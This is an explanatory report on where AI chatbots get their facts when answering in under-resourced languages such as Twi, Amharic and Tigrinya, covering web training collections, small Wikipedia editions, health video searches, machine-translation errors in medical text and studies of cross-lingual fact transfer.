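# Whose reference sources AI systems rely on when they answer in under-resourced languages

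## How an AI answer comes to rest on a source, and what gives a source authority

AI chatbots and search products answer factual questions, including questions about health, in many languages. The facts come from text that people wrote in a particular language for particular readers. Twi, Hausa and Tigrinya have millions of speakers but far less text than English, so an answer in one of those languages may rest on English or other foreign material, on translations, or on whatever local text exists. The most important texts here are reference sources, which people consult to settle a fact, such as encyclopedia articles, clinical guidelines and pages on a health ministry's website.

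The choice of source affects more than an answer's accuracy. An answer about depression that draws on American pages may follow American clinical practice and send the reader to American institutions, and a reader in Ghana has no easy way to notice this.

In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview "How is depression diagnosed?" in seven languages and recorded which sources the products cited. One of the languages was Twi, a form of Akan, the most widely spoken language of Ghana. The Twi version, by a native speaker, reads *Sɛn na yɛbɛhu sɛ obi wɔ awerɛhoyareɛ?*, or roughly "How will we know that someone has the sickness of sorrow?" This version has no separate word for diagnosis. An English speaker and a Twi speaker therefore enter slightly different questions, one in clinical vocabulary and one in everyday words, before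 any software processes them.

### Three routes from question to answer

The first route is recall, in which a model answers from what it absorbed in training, without looking anything up. *Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023), a primer for the Center for Democracy & Technology, describes a language model as a mathematical function that predicts which word is likely to come next. Given "I was a bad student, I used to skip", it assigns a high probability to "class", a low one to "rope" and almost none to "clamoring". Training on enormous amounts of text improves these predictions and leaves the model with a dense record of which words tend to occur together, but no documents to consult.

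When a model answers the English question by this route, it produces the kind of words that followed such questions in its training text, such as low mood, loss of interest, and a conversation with a doctor. The sources were chosen before anyone asked the question, when authors and publishers put some things on the web and not others, and when the developer decided what to collect and in what proportions. The model can name an institution in its answer, but the name is also predicted text and does not show that the institution's page supplied the facts.

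An answer in Twi may also draw on text in other languages, because developers usually train one model on many languages at once, and the model can then pick up connections between them. Nicholas and Bhatia give a Hindi example. The words *thaand* (cold) and *shaal* (shawl) may never appear in the same passage of the training text, but if *thaand* appears near "cold", *shaal* near "shawl", and "cold" near "shawl", the model can still relate the two Hindi words. In the same way, a model could answer the Twi question with facts that appeared only in English. The asker would see Twi sentences, with no sign of where the facts came from.

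The second route is retrieval, in which the system fetches documents when someone asks a question and writes its answer from them. Several parties, one after another, choose which documents it uses.

The model often determines whether to search at all. In a side experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent their questions directly to the companies' models, outside the consumer products. The OpenAI and Google models could use or ignore a search tool, while Perplexity's model always searches. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini searched in 50.3 percent of its 380 requests. When it did not search, its answers still averaged over 1,300 characters, with no citations. Adding "List your sources" to the question raised its search rate from 12.1 to 88.4 percent, so those three words can determine whether the model searches before answering the same question about depression.

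When ChatGPT searches the web, it typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries, sends them to outside search providers, and may send narrower ones after seeing the first results, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Search*. OpenAI does not specify on that page which language the rewritten queries are in. A question in Twi might be sent in Twi, in English or in both, and that choice largely determines which pages the search can return.

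The search provider then ranks the pages it has. OpenAI names Microsoft's Bing as one such provider for business and education accounts. Website owners must let OpenAI's crawler in if they want their sites to appear in ChatGPT's results. A health ministry's depression guideline is excluded before the ranking begins if the ministry blocks unfamiliar crawlers or keeps the guideline only on paper. The model writes an answer from the remaining pages and links to some of them.

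Companies also decide who gets this route. TechArena (2026) reported that on 5 March 2026 Google extended AI Overviews (the written summaries in its search results) and its AI Mode to 13 African languages, including Akan. Google said it chose the languages based on search usage.

The third route is the approved collection, a closed set of documents that an organisation chooses and from which a chatbot must answer. As in retrieval, software finds passages that match the question and the model writes from them, but here an identifiable organisation has picked the documents, and one can ask it why. If a Ghanaian health service loaded its own guidance on depression into such a system, people asking in English and in Twi would, in principle, get the same advice from the same document.

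Two things could still go wrong. If the guidance exists only in English, someone asking in Twi gets the model's translation, which the health service may never have checked. And if the collection has no relevant passage, the model may answer from recall unless the designers have found a way to prevent that. Some restrictions on sources are weaker than a closed list. OpenAI says that ChatGPT for Healthcare workspaces do not use Bing for web search, which excludes one search provider but does not specify which pages may be used instead.

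The choice of sources matters even to a reader who never opens a citation, mostly because the system has already made it by the time the links appear. On an ordinary results page, the user judges each site in a list. A conversational system composes one answer and picks the citations to go with it, so the platform judges the sources instead of the user. Nguyen and colleagues expect people to trust that answer more than they would a list of links. The pages the system retrieved can shape the wording whether or not anyone clicks. Citations are an imperfect record of that influence, because earlier audits found some that did not support the text beside them, but they are still the part of the process that outsiders can most easily count.

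### What makes a language under-resourced

An under-resourced language has little digital text and few language tools, however many people speak it. The field has no settled definition. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu et al., 2024) reviewed 150 research papers that used the phrase "low-resource" and found limited agreement on what it meant. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) argues that "low resource" sounds like a permanent property of a language, whereas "under-resourced" names a state that a language can leave, as Arabic has done.

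The most familiar measure of a language's data resources comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020). In it, Joshi, Santy and colleagues sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes by how much labelled and unlabelled data each had. Labelled data is text or speech that people have annotated for a purpose, such as sentences paired with their translations. They measured it by counting datasets in two large research catalogues. Unlabelled data is plain text, which they estimated from the number of Wikipedia pages in each language.

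| Class | Name | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Hopefuls | Zulu, Lao | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Indonesian, Afrikaans | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Underdogs | Russian, Dutch | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Winners | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

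Class 0 languages have virtually no plain text or labelled data. Class 1 languages have some plain text but almost no labelled data, and class 2 languages also have a small set of labelled datasets. Class 3 languages have a strong web presence but too little labelled data. Class 4 languages have nearly as much plain text as class 5 languages but less labelled data. Joshi and colleagues treat classes 0 to 2 as having limited or no resources, which is roughly what "under-resourced" means.

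The scheme is crude in ways that matter for factual questions. It deliberately counts each dataset as one unit, whatever its size, because hours of speech and pairs of sentences have no common measure. More importantly, neither count reflects what the text is about. A language could move up a class because of parliamentary transcripts and still have no page on depression. The counts also date from 2020. A newer index, *ABAQUS* (2026), replaces the classes with a continuous score over six kinds of resource, including how well linguists have documented the language.

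Still, the classes help readers avoid overgeneralizing results. Turkish and Hindi, which appear often in research on multilingual AI, are in Joshi and colleagues' top two classes. Nguyen and colleagues, who used three broader tiers, put Hindi in the middle one and Twi and Nepali in the lowest, so a finding about Hindi is weak evidence about Twi.

The amount of text available in a language depends only loosely, if at all, on its number of speakers. *AfrIFact* (2026), which introduces a fact-checking dataset for African languages, lists speaker numbers beside the amount of text in MADLAD, a large multilingual collection of web pages. Twi has about 9 million speakers and 25 megabytes of text. Shona has 11 million speakers and 266 megabytes, more than ten times as much text. Yoruba has 46 million speakers but slightly less text than Shona.

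Another web collection, FineWeb2, shows a similar imbalance. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) reports that the collection holds 2.46 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Afrikaans and 1.05 billion of Swahili, although Swahili has many times more speakers. Twi has 10.6 million tokens, about one percent of the Swahili figure.

### Accuracy, mandate and acceptance

Suppose a system finds several sources on how doctors diagnose depression. People who call one of them "authoritative" may mean that it is right (accuracy), that it is officially charged with giving advice (mandate), or that the community it advises trusts it (acceptance). The word rarely causes trouble because a single source often has all three.

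Spanish shows how they separate. In Nguyen and colleagues' audit, questions in Spanish led most often to Spanish-language pages on United States government sites, such as the Spanish section of MedlinePlus, a public health information service. Imagine that a woman in Bogotá asks about depression and gets that page. Its account of the symptoms may be perfectly sound, so on accuracy MedlinePlus is a good choice. But no American agency has the job of advising Colombians. That mandate belongs to Colombia's own health ministry. And the source she would act on might be neither of these. It might be the local hospital that treated her mother. (The woman is invented. The general worry is the one that Nguyen and colleagues raise: users outside the United States may know their own national authorities or locally recognised institutions better, and those may serve them better.)

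Which ground for authority should take priority depends on what the person needs to know. Whether loss of interest is a symptom of depression depends on evidence, and a ministry that contradicted the evidence would be wrong. Colombian institutions decide who may make a diagnosis in Colombia and where to go for one, so even an excellent American page is no help with those questions. Community acceptance is a separate ground. It doesn't prove that a source is accurate, but people may not use correct advice from a source they don't trust.

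The three routes also tend to favour different grounds for authority. Recall favours whatever the training text repeated often. Repetition is not one of the three grounds, though it may overlap with accuracy on well-covered subjects. Web search aims mainly at accuracy, because it ranks pages on signals meant to identify relevant and reliable ones. An approved collection can start from mandate if the organisation that assembles it is officially responsible for doing so. Acceptance is the hardest to build in because it depends on the readers.

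### The language of the question and the country of the asker

It is tempting to treat "a Twi answer" and "an answer for Ghana" as the same thing. Two askers show why they differ.

The first is a Nigerian in Lagos who asks in English how depression is diagnosed. Someone in Ohio would type the same words. A model that answers from recall, with no information about the user's location, can't tell the two apart. Retrieval can do a little better. OpenAI says that ChatGPT estimates a user's general location from the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and may pass that location to search providers. So the Nigerian may get Nigerian results, if Nigerian pages exist and rank well. But the language of the question doesn't indicate that the user wants them, and many American and British pages in English could appear instead.

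The second is a Twi speaker who lives in London. An AI system could infer Ghana from her language or Britain from her internet connection. Britain's National Health Service has the mandate to advise her, but it publishes mainly in English, and the sources she trusts may be Ghanaian. If she moved back to Ghana, the official guidance might also be in English, since that is the country's official language.

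Any measure of how "local" a set of citations is should specify whether "local" refers to the asker's country or the asker's language. If every page cited to the man in Lagos is in English, they all match his language, but there may not be a Nigerian source among them. An English page from the National Health Service doesn't match the language of the woman in London, but it comes from the authority responsible for her care. Nguyen and colleagues therefore computed two figures. The first counted only pages whose web addresses had the country code of a place associated with the language. The second also counted pages whose addresses contained a sign of the language itself. For Twi, the first figure was 2.5 percent of citations and the second was 37.6 percent.

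Their audit has the same ambiguity. Everyone who typed in the questions was in the United States, and their IP addresses showed it, so the Twi questions appeared to come from Twi speakers in America. The same questions typed in Kumasi might bring back different sources.

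## What reference material exists in under-resourced languages, and who wrote it

An AI system can only recall or retrieve what somebody has already written. The widest view of that writing comes from people who gather web pages to train language models. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the collection of that name, the source of the Twi and Swahili token counts above. They took 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering 2013 to 2024, and used software to sort the non-English pages by language. The resulting 20 terabytes of text cover 1,868 language-script pairs. (Arabic in Arabic letters and Arabic in Latin letters are two pairs, so there are fewer languages than pairs.) In 1,320 of these pairs, about 70 percent, more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites.

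### Mostly scripture

To reach that figure, Penedo and colleagues listed the web domains behind the documents in each low-resource language and averaged each domain's share across the languages. They found the same sites repeatedly and labelled the most common ones by hand, about 40 as Bible-related and four as belonging to Wikipedia and its sister projects. They then calculated the fraction of each language's documents that came from these sites.

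Bible sites account for most of the total. Wikipedia supplies only a small fraction of the documents in most languages, so describing the collection as "Bible or Wikipedia" overstates how much of it is encyclopedic.

The figure counts documents, so a one-line stub counts as much as a long chapter. The labels apply to whole sites, some of which, such as the Jehovah's Witnesses' site, publish more than scripture. At least 846 of the 1,320 collections have 1,000 documents or fewer, since only 474 of all the pairs have more, and a single Bible website can easily supply most of a collection that small. The figure is therefore weak evidence about larger under-resourced languages such as Amharic, with 428,373 documents, or Swahili, with 1.2 million.

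The sorting software may also have shaped the result. It learned to recognise many languages from Bible translations, because these were often the only clean text available. It may therefore identify a chapter of Genesis more reliably than a clinic's leaflet in the same language, so some leaflets that appear to be missing may exist. Penedo and colleagues attribute the Bible's dominance to both the shortage of text online and the software's narrow training, but they don't say how much each contributes.

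The software can also make the opposite mistake and file pages from a large language under a small related one. These misfiled pages sometimes make up more than 90 percent of the small language's collection, so a raw page count can greatly overstate how much text the language has. Roughly a third of the languages had contamination scores above 10 percent, and the team filtered those again using lists of words that are common in one language and rare in others.

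For factual questions, what a collection contains matters more than its size. A model that learns a language mainly from scripture can pick up its grammar and much of its everyday vocabulary, including words for fever, sorrow and leprosy, but it will not learn how to store insulin or even a word for it. Because the Bible is the same book in every language, a thousand translations add very few facts to what a model already has from English. The facts in a health answer, and perhaps the medical terms, would have to come from text in another language. This is an inference from what the collections contain. Penedo and colleagues trained and tested models in 14 languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Turkish, but none from the group with only a few hundred documents.

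### Encyclopedias with a handful of editors

For many languages, Wikipedia is the closest thing to a general reference work. *Low-resourced Languages and Online Knowledge Repositories* (Nigatu, Canny and Chasins, 2024) covers the editions in three of Ethiopia's most widely spoken languages. English Wikipedia had 6.6 million articles at the time, compared with 15,190 in Amharic, 1,258 in Afan Oromo and 257 in Tigrinya. Wikipedia's statistics listed seven active editors for Amharic, two for Afan Oromo and none for Tigrinya.

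A reader can use even less than these counts suggest. Most articles in the three editions are only one or two sentences long. Thousands of the Amharic articles are stubs about single years of the Gregorian calendar, and often two or three cover the same year under different spellings. On the Tigrinya main page, about 3 percent of the links led to a full, relevant article and 20 percent led to pages that did not exist. The Amharic main page featured an article on the Big Mac, although Ethiopia has no McDonald's restaurants. Awra Amba, a famous Ethiopian community, had articles in five languages but not in any Ethiopian language.

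To find out what holds contributors back, Nigatu and colleagues read the editions' discussion forums and then watched 14 people, ten of whom had never contributed before, try to write an article. Typing itself was a problem because Amharic and Tigrinya use the Ge'ez script, and one lecturer needed three keystrokes on his Latin keyboard for a single letter. Such problems are common. Mainstream devices, operating systems and browsers lack support for more than 6,000 of the world's roughly 7,000 living languages, according to *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, a white paper from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

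Contributors would be short of sources to cite even with better keyboards. Wikipedia expects them to support what they write with published sources, and six of the 14 participants struggled to find scholarly work. Some knew of suitable books that existed only on paper. When participants searched Google in their own languages, they got pages in other languages or social media posts, usually political ones. One man who wanted to expand an Amharic stub about a town in Tigray gave up after repeated searches. Others used an English source instead, wrote the missing source themselves, or looked for references in other Wikipedia articles.

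Universities contribute to this shortage. A lecturer in the study described teaching and collecting questionnaires in Amharic or Tigrinya, then translating the results into English so that the work "becomes research". Anyone who writes about those results in Tigrinya then has to cite an English text, even though the information came from Tigrinya speakers. Sources published in a local language may also not be accepted by Wikipedia editors working in other languages. A history professor said that English Wikipedia's editors had rejected her article about a famous Ethiopian because they could not read its Amharic sources.

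Knowledge passed on orally is in a worse position because it has not been published. One participant could not find online any of the poems and stories her father used to tell his children at night. Another had asked students in southern Ethiopia for stories about prominent local figures, and one student brought an account of Aku Manoye, a powerful woman from Sidamo whom the participant had never heard of. A contributor who heard such a story from her grandmother cannot cite it until somebody records and publishes it. Participants noted that most research publications about their communities came from Europeans, so the rule can exclude a community's own account while allowing an outsider's.

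There is still a good reason for the rule. Readers cannot check an anonymous editor's report of what an elder said, and the requirement that excludes Aku Manoye also excludes an untested cure for cancer. But elders' testimony is evidence about their community's history, and readers could check what an elder said if a published recording gave the speaker's name, the place and the date. The same kind of recording about the dose of a drug would establish only that somebody believes it. A citation rule could therefore accept recordings as sources for community history without accepting them for medical claims. Some communities may also prefer to keep their knowledge off Wikipedia, and Nigatu and colleagues think that choice should be theirs.

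### When software fills the gaps

A Wikipedia edition can grow without many writers. Ladin, a small Romance language of the Italian Alps, has a Wikipedia with 183,269 articles and 40 active registered users. In 2022 it grew from 10,000 to 40,000 articles in about five months, which suggests automation. Bots can produce serviceable stubs from a database, but machine translation is riskier when the software handles the language badly, especially if nobody corrects the output.

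The clearest case is Greenlandic, an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, whose Wikipedia the Wikimedia movement decided to close. In Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, a member of the Language Committee, which rules on such proposals, explains why. Over two decades, only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed, and most articles were short or unintelligible. Experimental Greenlandic translators, and later tools such as Google Translate, had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language. The software allowed people to add pages that almost no one was there to correct, though it did not cause the lack of Greenlandic-speaking contributors.

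Other editions may have similar problems on a larger scale. Volunteers working on four African-language editions told *MIT Technology Review* in 2025 that they estimated 40 to 60 percent of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. These informed estimates are good evidence that the practice is common, but weaker evidence of how common it is, because they were not counted from a sample.

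Wikipedia's guidance on translation calls an unedited machine translation left as an article "worse than nothing". Two of the Ethiopian novices ran into the kind of error this guidance is meant to prevent. One used software to translate an article about a Muslim ruler, and the Amharic output said that he had married his own daughter, when he had married somebody else's. Another was working on *Gumaa*, an Oromo custom for settling the conflict that follows a homicide, which the software translated as a "killing or murder institution". Both participants knew the language and caught the mistakes, which a well-meaning editor who didn't know it would have published.

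Many people who work on small Wikipedias worry about a loop in which software writes faulty articles, developers collect them as training text, models learn the faults, and people use the models to write more articles. The evidence for these steps is uneven. Uncorrected machine text certainly reaches Wikipedia, and training collections such as FineWeb2 certainly include Wikipedia text.

In one documented case, flawed Wikipedia editions also affected how developers select training text. Penedo and colleagues used Wikipedia as a sample of normal writing in each language and based some of their filters on it. Some editions contained so much English that English words appeared in the team's lists of those languages' most frequent words. The team noticed the problem and dealt with it, but plausible nonsense in a language that nobody on a team can read would be much harder to notice than English.

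The rest of the loop is still mostly conjecture. Someone could test it by training two models on the same data, with and without the machine-translated articles, and comparing what they write, or by tracing an invented word from an article into a model's output and back into a new article. Neither the Greenlandic decision nor the FineWeb2 paper contains such a test. The fear is reasonable, and it should be greatest for languages in which Wikipedia makes up much of the available text. Bad encyclopedia articles matter less where nearly all of the text is scripture.

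### What a health search brings up

Someone who finds no article may try a video instead. *Into the Void* (Nigatu, Abdelkadir and colleagues, 2025) examined what YouTube and TikTok return for health searches in Amharic and Tigrinya. The team chose 35 conditions, giving priority to those most common among Ethiopians and Eritreans, such as tuberculosis, diabetes and depression. For YouTube, native speakers wrote 465 queries, 219 in Amharic and 246 in Tigrinya, about prevention, symptoms, treatment and cure, with variants for different spellings and disease names. The top ten results for each query came to 1,560 different videos. On TikTok, the team searched only for the condition names and collected 397 videos from the last three months of 2024.

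Advice about food and natural remedies dominated the results. Words such as "foods", "ginger" and "rosemary" stood out in a statistical analysis of titles and descriptions. Religious content was also prominent, mainly in response to questions about mental health. The query "what are medications for anxiety?" returned a prayer video more than an hour and a half long, with 1.8 million views.

The team then coded the credibility of 50 videos, 40 from YouTube and ten from TikTok, choosing the most viewed in each group of conditions. They looked at how recent each video was, whether it was based on facts and cited sources, who had made it, and whether it was selling something. Only two videos, both on YouTube, cited their sources. Most creators were individuals whose credentials were hard to check. The team confirmed that five were doctors by following links to their profiles elsewhere, but neither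 platform had verified any creator as a medical source. Every channel that disclosed a location gave one outside Ethiopia and Eritrea, usually the United States, though at least one of these creators seemed to live in Ethiopia.

These were the most popular videos, so they show what people watch, not what the average result is like. Only one person coded each video, so the study could not measure agreement between coders. Even so, the absence of institutions is striking. The person leading the prayer has more acceptance, in the sense introduced earlier, than most health ministries could expect, but a viewer with a question about medication will not find the answer in the video. Nigatu and colleagues do not dismiss religious support for mental health, and they suggest working with religious leaders like one in their sample who told viewers that he did not oppose medical help.

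Many results did not match the question at all. The team found five causes and ordered them by how much deliberate human manipulation each involved, from none to a lot.

| Cause of the mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| Borrowed medical terms, such as an English name in Ge'ez letters | Queries about HPV returned videos about computer problems and acid reflux |
| Medical terms that resemble each other | Amharic queries about anaemia (*dem manes*, "blood decline") returned videos about blood pressure (*dem bezat*) |
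| Sensitive conditions | An Amharic query about curing syphilis returned videos in Arabic and English |
| Critical conditions | A query about curing breast cancer returned videos about fruit that kills cancer in minutes |
| Popular non-medical terms that creators add as tags | A query about meningitis returned a video about the evil eye, tagged with television shows and politicians |

A *data void* is a search topic with so little reliable material that weak or manipulative material fills the results. Nigatu and colleagues take the idea from earlier work on search engines in English and add the *data horizon*, the zone just before the void. Results there are already becoming less relevant and reliable because the language has little text online, the search software handles its words badly, and the platform ranks videos for social appeal and has not verified the doctors. Nobody has yet set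 out to exploit the gap. The idea is useful in practice because people can look for these conditions in advance, whereas they usually discover a data void after it has done harm.

The boundary is blurry, though. The paper gives no measurement for placing a topic on one side or the other, and the creators who tag an evil-eye video with politicians' names are already manipulating the results. The team collected only the top ten videos, so its results don't show whether good ones are missing or just hard to find. If sound Amharic videos about anaemia exist further down the list, better search would bring them up, but if there are none, someone has to make them. The study covered two languages and two video platforms, but no AI products. A chatbot searching the open web for Tigrinya health pages might find a different mixture.

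### Translating what already exists

Translation looks like the quickest way to fill these gaps, because sound health information already exists in English. Wiki Project Med, a volunteer organisation, improves Wikipedia's medical articles and organises their translation into other languages. The AfriDOC-MT dataset includes translations of 334 World Health Organization documents into five African languages, including Amharic. *Accelerating Human Translation of Public Health Information into Low-Resource Languages* (Stasinou, Biberauer and colleagues, 2022) discusses using machine translation to speed up human translation in emergencies, when people need advice quickly.

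With Abstract Wikipedia, a Wikimedia Foundation project, editors would store a statement once in a language-independent form, and small programs would turn it into a sentence in each language, so no one would have to translate it. Denny Vrandečić, a co-founder of the database Wikidata, sketched the idea in 2013 with a template that could produce either "Berlin is the capital of Germany" or its German equivalent. The current project began in 2020. Wikifunctions, the library that holds the programs, opened in 2023, and Abstract Wikipedia itself is still in development. Even when it works, someone will have to supply the grammar and vocabulary of each language, which will be hard for an edition with two active editors. A paragraph on when to take a child with fever to hospital is also much harder to generate than a sentence about Berlin.

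Most people who need a translation today will use software, which can make serious errors in health text. In *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025) used Google Translate to translate 500 English sentences into Amharic and 500 into Tigrinya. Half came from World Health Organization pages and half from a Boston hospital's discharge summaries. Native speakers judged whether each translation kept the meaning and how much clinical harm it could do, and a physician who speaks both languages checked their labels. The translations were inadequate for 38.5 percent of the World Health Organization sentences and 46.6 percent of the hospital sentences.

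The kinds of error are more informative than the percentages, which don't represent an ordinary leaflet. The team wanted many kinds of error in the sample, so they translated candidate sentences into the target language and back into English, and made sure to include some that came back badly changed. They also selected sentences by the number of medical terms. Google Translate may have improved since then.

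Medical terms caused most of the dangerous mistranslations. In Tigrinya, the software consistently turned "antibiotic" into "insecticide", so a patient would read that the hospital was sending them home with insecticide to swallow. It also turned "gonorrhoea" into "diabetes" and "smallpox" into "syphilis". In Amharic, it translated "blood count" as the phrase for blood pressure, the same phrase that had skewed the video search about anaemia. An English idiom about weaning down a medication became an instruction to cut off breasts, but a reader would recognise that as a mistake.

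Omissions are harder to spot. One Amharic translation gave the dose and schedule for amoxicillin but left out the name of the drug. Another dropped the "non" from "strict non-weight bearing", which reversed the doctor's instruction. *Error Analysis of Tigrinya* (2023) tested three translation systems on articles about politics, business, culture and science, and also found that omission and mistranslation were the most frequent problems, so the weakness is not limited to medicine.

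Nigatu and colleagues tried two ways to improve translations without changing the translation software. In one, a language model first rewrote the English sentence more plainly. In the other, the software translated the English into Arabic, which is related to both target languages and has far more data, and then into Amharic or Tigrinya. Both methods increased the number of error-free translations. For hospital sentences, rewriting cut the share of high-risk Amharic translations by 3.6 percentage points, and translating through Arabic cut the Tigrinya share by 6.8 points. But rewriting sometimes added details missing from the original, and neither method stopped "antibiotic" from becoming "insecticide". A clearer English sentence will not help if the software has no correct Tigrinya word for something. The team suggests collecting translations of medical terms into a dictionary for training,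 which seems a sensible place to start because these errors recur so regularly.

Translations of general health information were safer than those of hospital text. Among the inadequate Amharic translations, one general sentence contained a life-threatening error, compared with 7.75 percent of the hospital sentences. This may be a reason to use translation software for encyclopedia articles and public leaflets, at least in Amharic, but a faulty article can stay online for years and end up in a training collection, while a discharge note reaches one patient.

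The case for translation therefore depends on who checks it. Jessica Jue, a doctor at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, reports that ChatGPT and Google Translate both produced nonsensical phrases and invented words in Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali, and recommends using neither unless a certified translator verifies the result. That is sound advice for a hospital with interpreters on call, but the Tigrinya Wikipedia has no active editors to check translations.

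Even a good translator may lack a usable word. Participants in the Wikipedia study by Nigatu and colleagues said that the formal Amharic and Tigrinya terms for scientific ideas often come from classical Ge'ez roots that people don't use in conversation. The translator can use one of these terms, which many readers won't know, or write the English word in Ge'ez letters. People do this with HPV, but searching for it that way may bring up a video about computer viruses.

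## How facts learned in one language reach answers in another

Cross-lingual transfer occurs when a model answers from memory in one language, such as Twi, using facts it learned in another. Transfer works much better for some facts and language pairs than for others, so it partly determines whose knowledge appears in the answer.

### Inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the lists of numbers that represent the words so far, and a final step turns the last layer's numbers into a prediction of the next word. With a technique called the logit lens, researchers can apply that final step to a middle layer's numbers to see which word the model would predict if it stopped there.

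Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, used it on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. They gave the model the openings of simple factual sentences, such as "The main religion in Thailand is", in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. When the model completed a Japanese sentence correctly, the English answer usually appeared before the Japanese one. The English answer began to rise in the ranking of candidate words around layer 10 and on average reached the top around layer 21. The Japanese word overtook it only in the last layers.

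This suggests that the model retrieves the fact from a part of the network that several languages share and that is heavily biased towards English, then converts the answer into the language of the question. Either step can fail. The model answered correctly 21.3 percent of the time. In 21.7 percent of the errors, the correct English answer appeared in the middle layers, but the correct word in the other language never became the model's top prediction. In the other 78.3 percent of the errors, even the English answer did not appear.

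*PolyFact* (2026) gives an example in which a model given a Spanish prompt retrieves "London" but fails to convert it to "Londres". *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) finds that many errors occur at this same step, when the model switches language in its final layers and a wrong word replaces the right one.

A model can fail to convert an English answer even when it can translate the word. When Lu and colleagues asked the same model to translate the English answers, it got 56.1 percent of them right. So they averaged the model's internal numbers over many translation prompts, subtracted the average over many factual prompts, and added the difference at layer 21 while the model completed a factual sentence. Among cases where the model had found the correct English answer, the share that ended in a correct final answer rose from 39.6 to 67.7 percent. A second adjustment at an early layer, which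 they derived from prompts containing five solved examples, helped the model find the English answer. Together, the two adjustments raised accuracy by 19 points on average. Putting the five solved examples in the prompt raised it more.

These interventions are better evidence than the logit lens alone, because they changed the answers as the explanation predicts. But Lu and colleagues tested only one small model on one-word answers in five foreign languages, all with plenty of text. A paragraph about diabetes requires many conversions, any of which can fail.

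Some facts don't seem to reach the shared part. In an example from *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025), a model correctly recalls in Arabic that Rashed Al Shashai is from Saudi Arabia, but fails when the question is in English or Swahili, so switching from Swahili to English doesn't help with a fact like this.

### Testing which facts cross over

Measuring transfer without examining a model's internals requires facts that appeared in its training data in only one language. For *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for such facts in Wikipedia. They chose articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, used a language model to write a question about each, and had people check the questions and their translations into the other 11. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films, and the answer is Tobias Meister, who had an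 article only in German. The test has 384 questions in 12 languages, and models must answer without searching.

Its *transfer score* is the percentage of the questions a model answers correctly in the original language that it also answers correctly in another. GPT-4o had the best score in early 2025, at 67. Goldman and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash with different hints. The model scored 62.3 with no hint, 70.0 when they named the language that held the answer, and 75.8 when they added the title of the Wikipedia article. When they supplied the source passage in its original language, it scored 96.0. The model could therefore read a passage in German, for example, and answer in Hindi almost perfectly, so most of the difficulty lay in recalling the fact.

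Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, ran ECLeKTic on 20 newer models and found a flaw in the transfer score. If a model answers a question correctly four times out of ten in every language, nothing is lost between languages. But its transfer score on that question will be about 40, because a correct answer in German doesn't guarantee a correct one in Hindi on the next try.

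Their alternative, the Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score, avoids this by asking each question ten times in each language. They fit the line *t = ms* across all questions, where *s* is the share of correct answers in the original language and *t* is the average share in the others. The slope *m* is the score. With a score of 0.85, a model that always answers a question correctly in the original language answers it correctly 85 percent of the time in the others. If it is right half the time in the original language, it is right 42.5 percent of the time in the others.

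| Model | Correct answers in other languages (%) | Transfer score | HAT score (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5 | 78.0 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1 | 70.0 | 74.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.4 | 61.0 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.6 | 55.3 | 68.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 18.0 | 53.5 | 80.1 |

The larger of the two GPT-OSS models answers many more questions correctly in other languages than the smaller one, but its HAT score is hardly any higher. It holds more facts but fails to recall about the same proportion of them when questioned in another language.

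Bajpai and colleagues conclude that transfer is nearly solved for reasoning tasks such as school mathematics but has stalled for facts. Facts do seem to lag behind reasoning, but "stalled" seems too strong. In their simpler comparison, which divided the models by whether their training data ended before January 2025, the median HAT score on ECLeKTic rose from 65.2 for the older group to 75.0 for the newer. A different analysis, which let some newer models count with the older ones, showed no gain.

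Part of the improvement comes from letting models write out their reasoning before they answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a HAT score of 60.4 without this step and 81.7 with it. About 95 percent of the reasoning was in English, regardless of the question's language, although the team did not see the model translate whole questions. English therefore serves as a working language in the written reasoning as well as in the middle layers.

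Writing systems matter too. Averaged over 20 models, the HAT score on ECLeKTic was 79.1 between languages that share a script and 61.7 between languages that don't. The mathematics test showed almost no difference. Names may explain why the tests differ, because "Tobias Meister" looks the same in German and Spanish, but a Hindi or Hebrew answer has to spell it in different letters. Facts from English might therefore reach Twi, which uses Latin letters, more easily than Tigrinya, which doesn't, but ECLeKTic can't test this because it includes no African languages.

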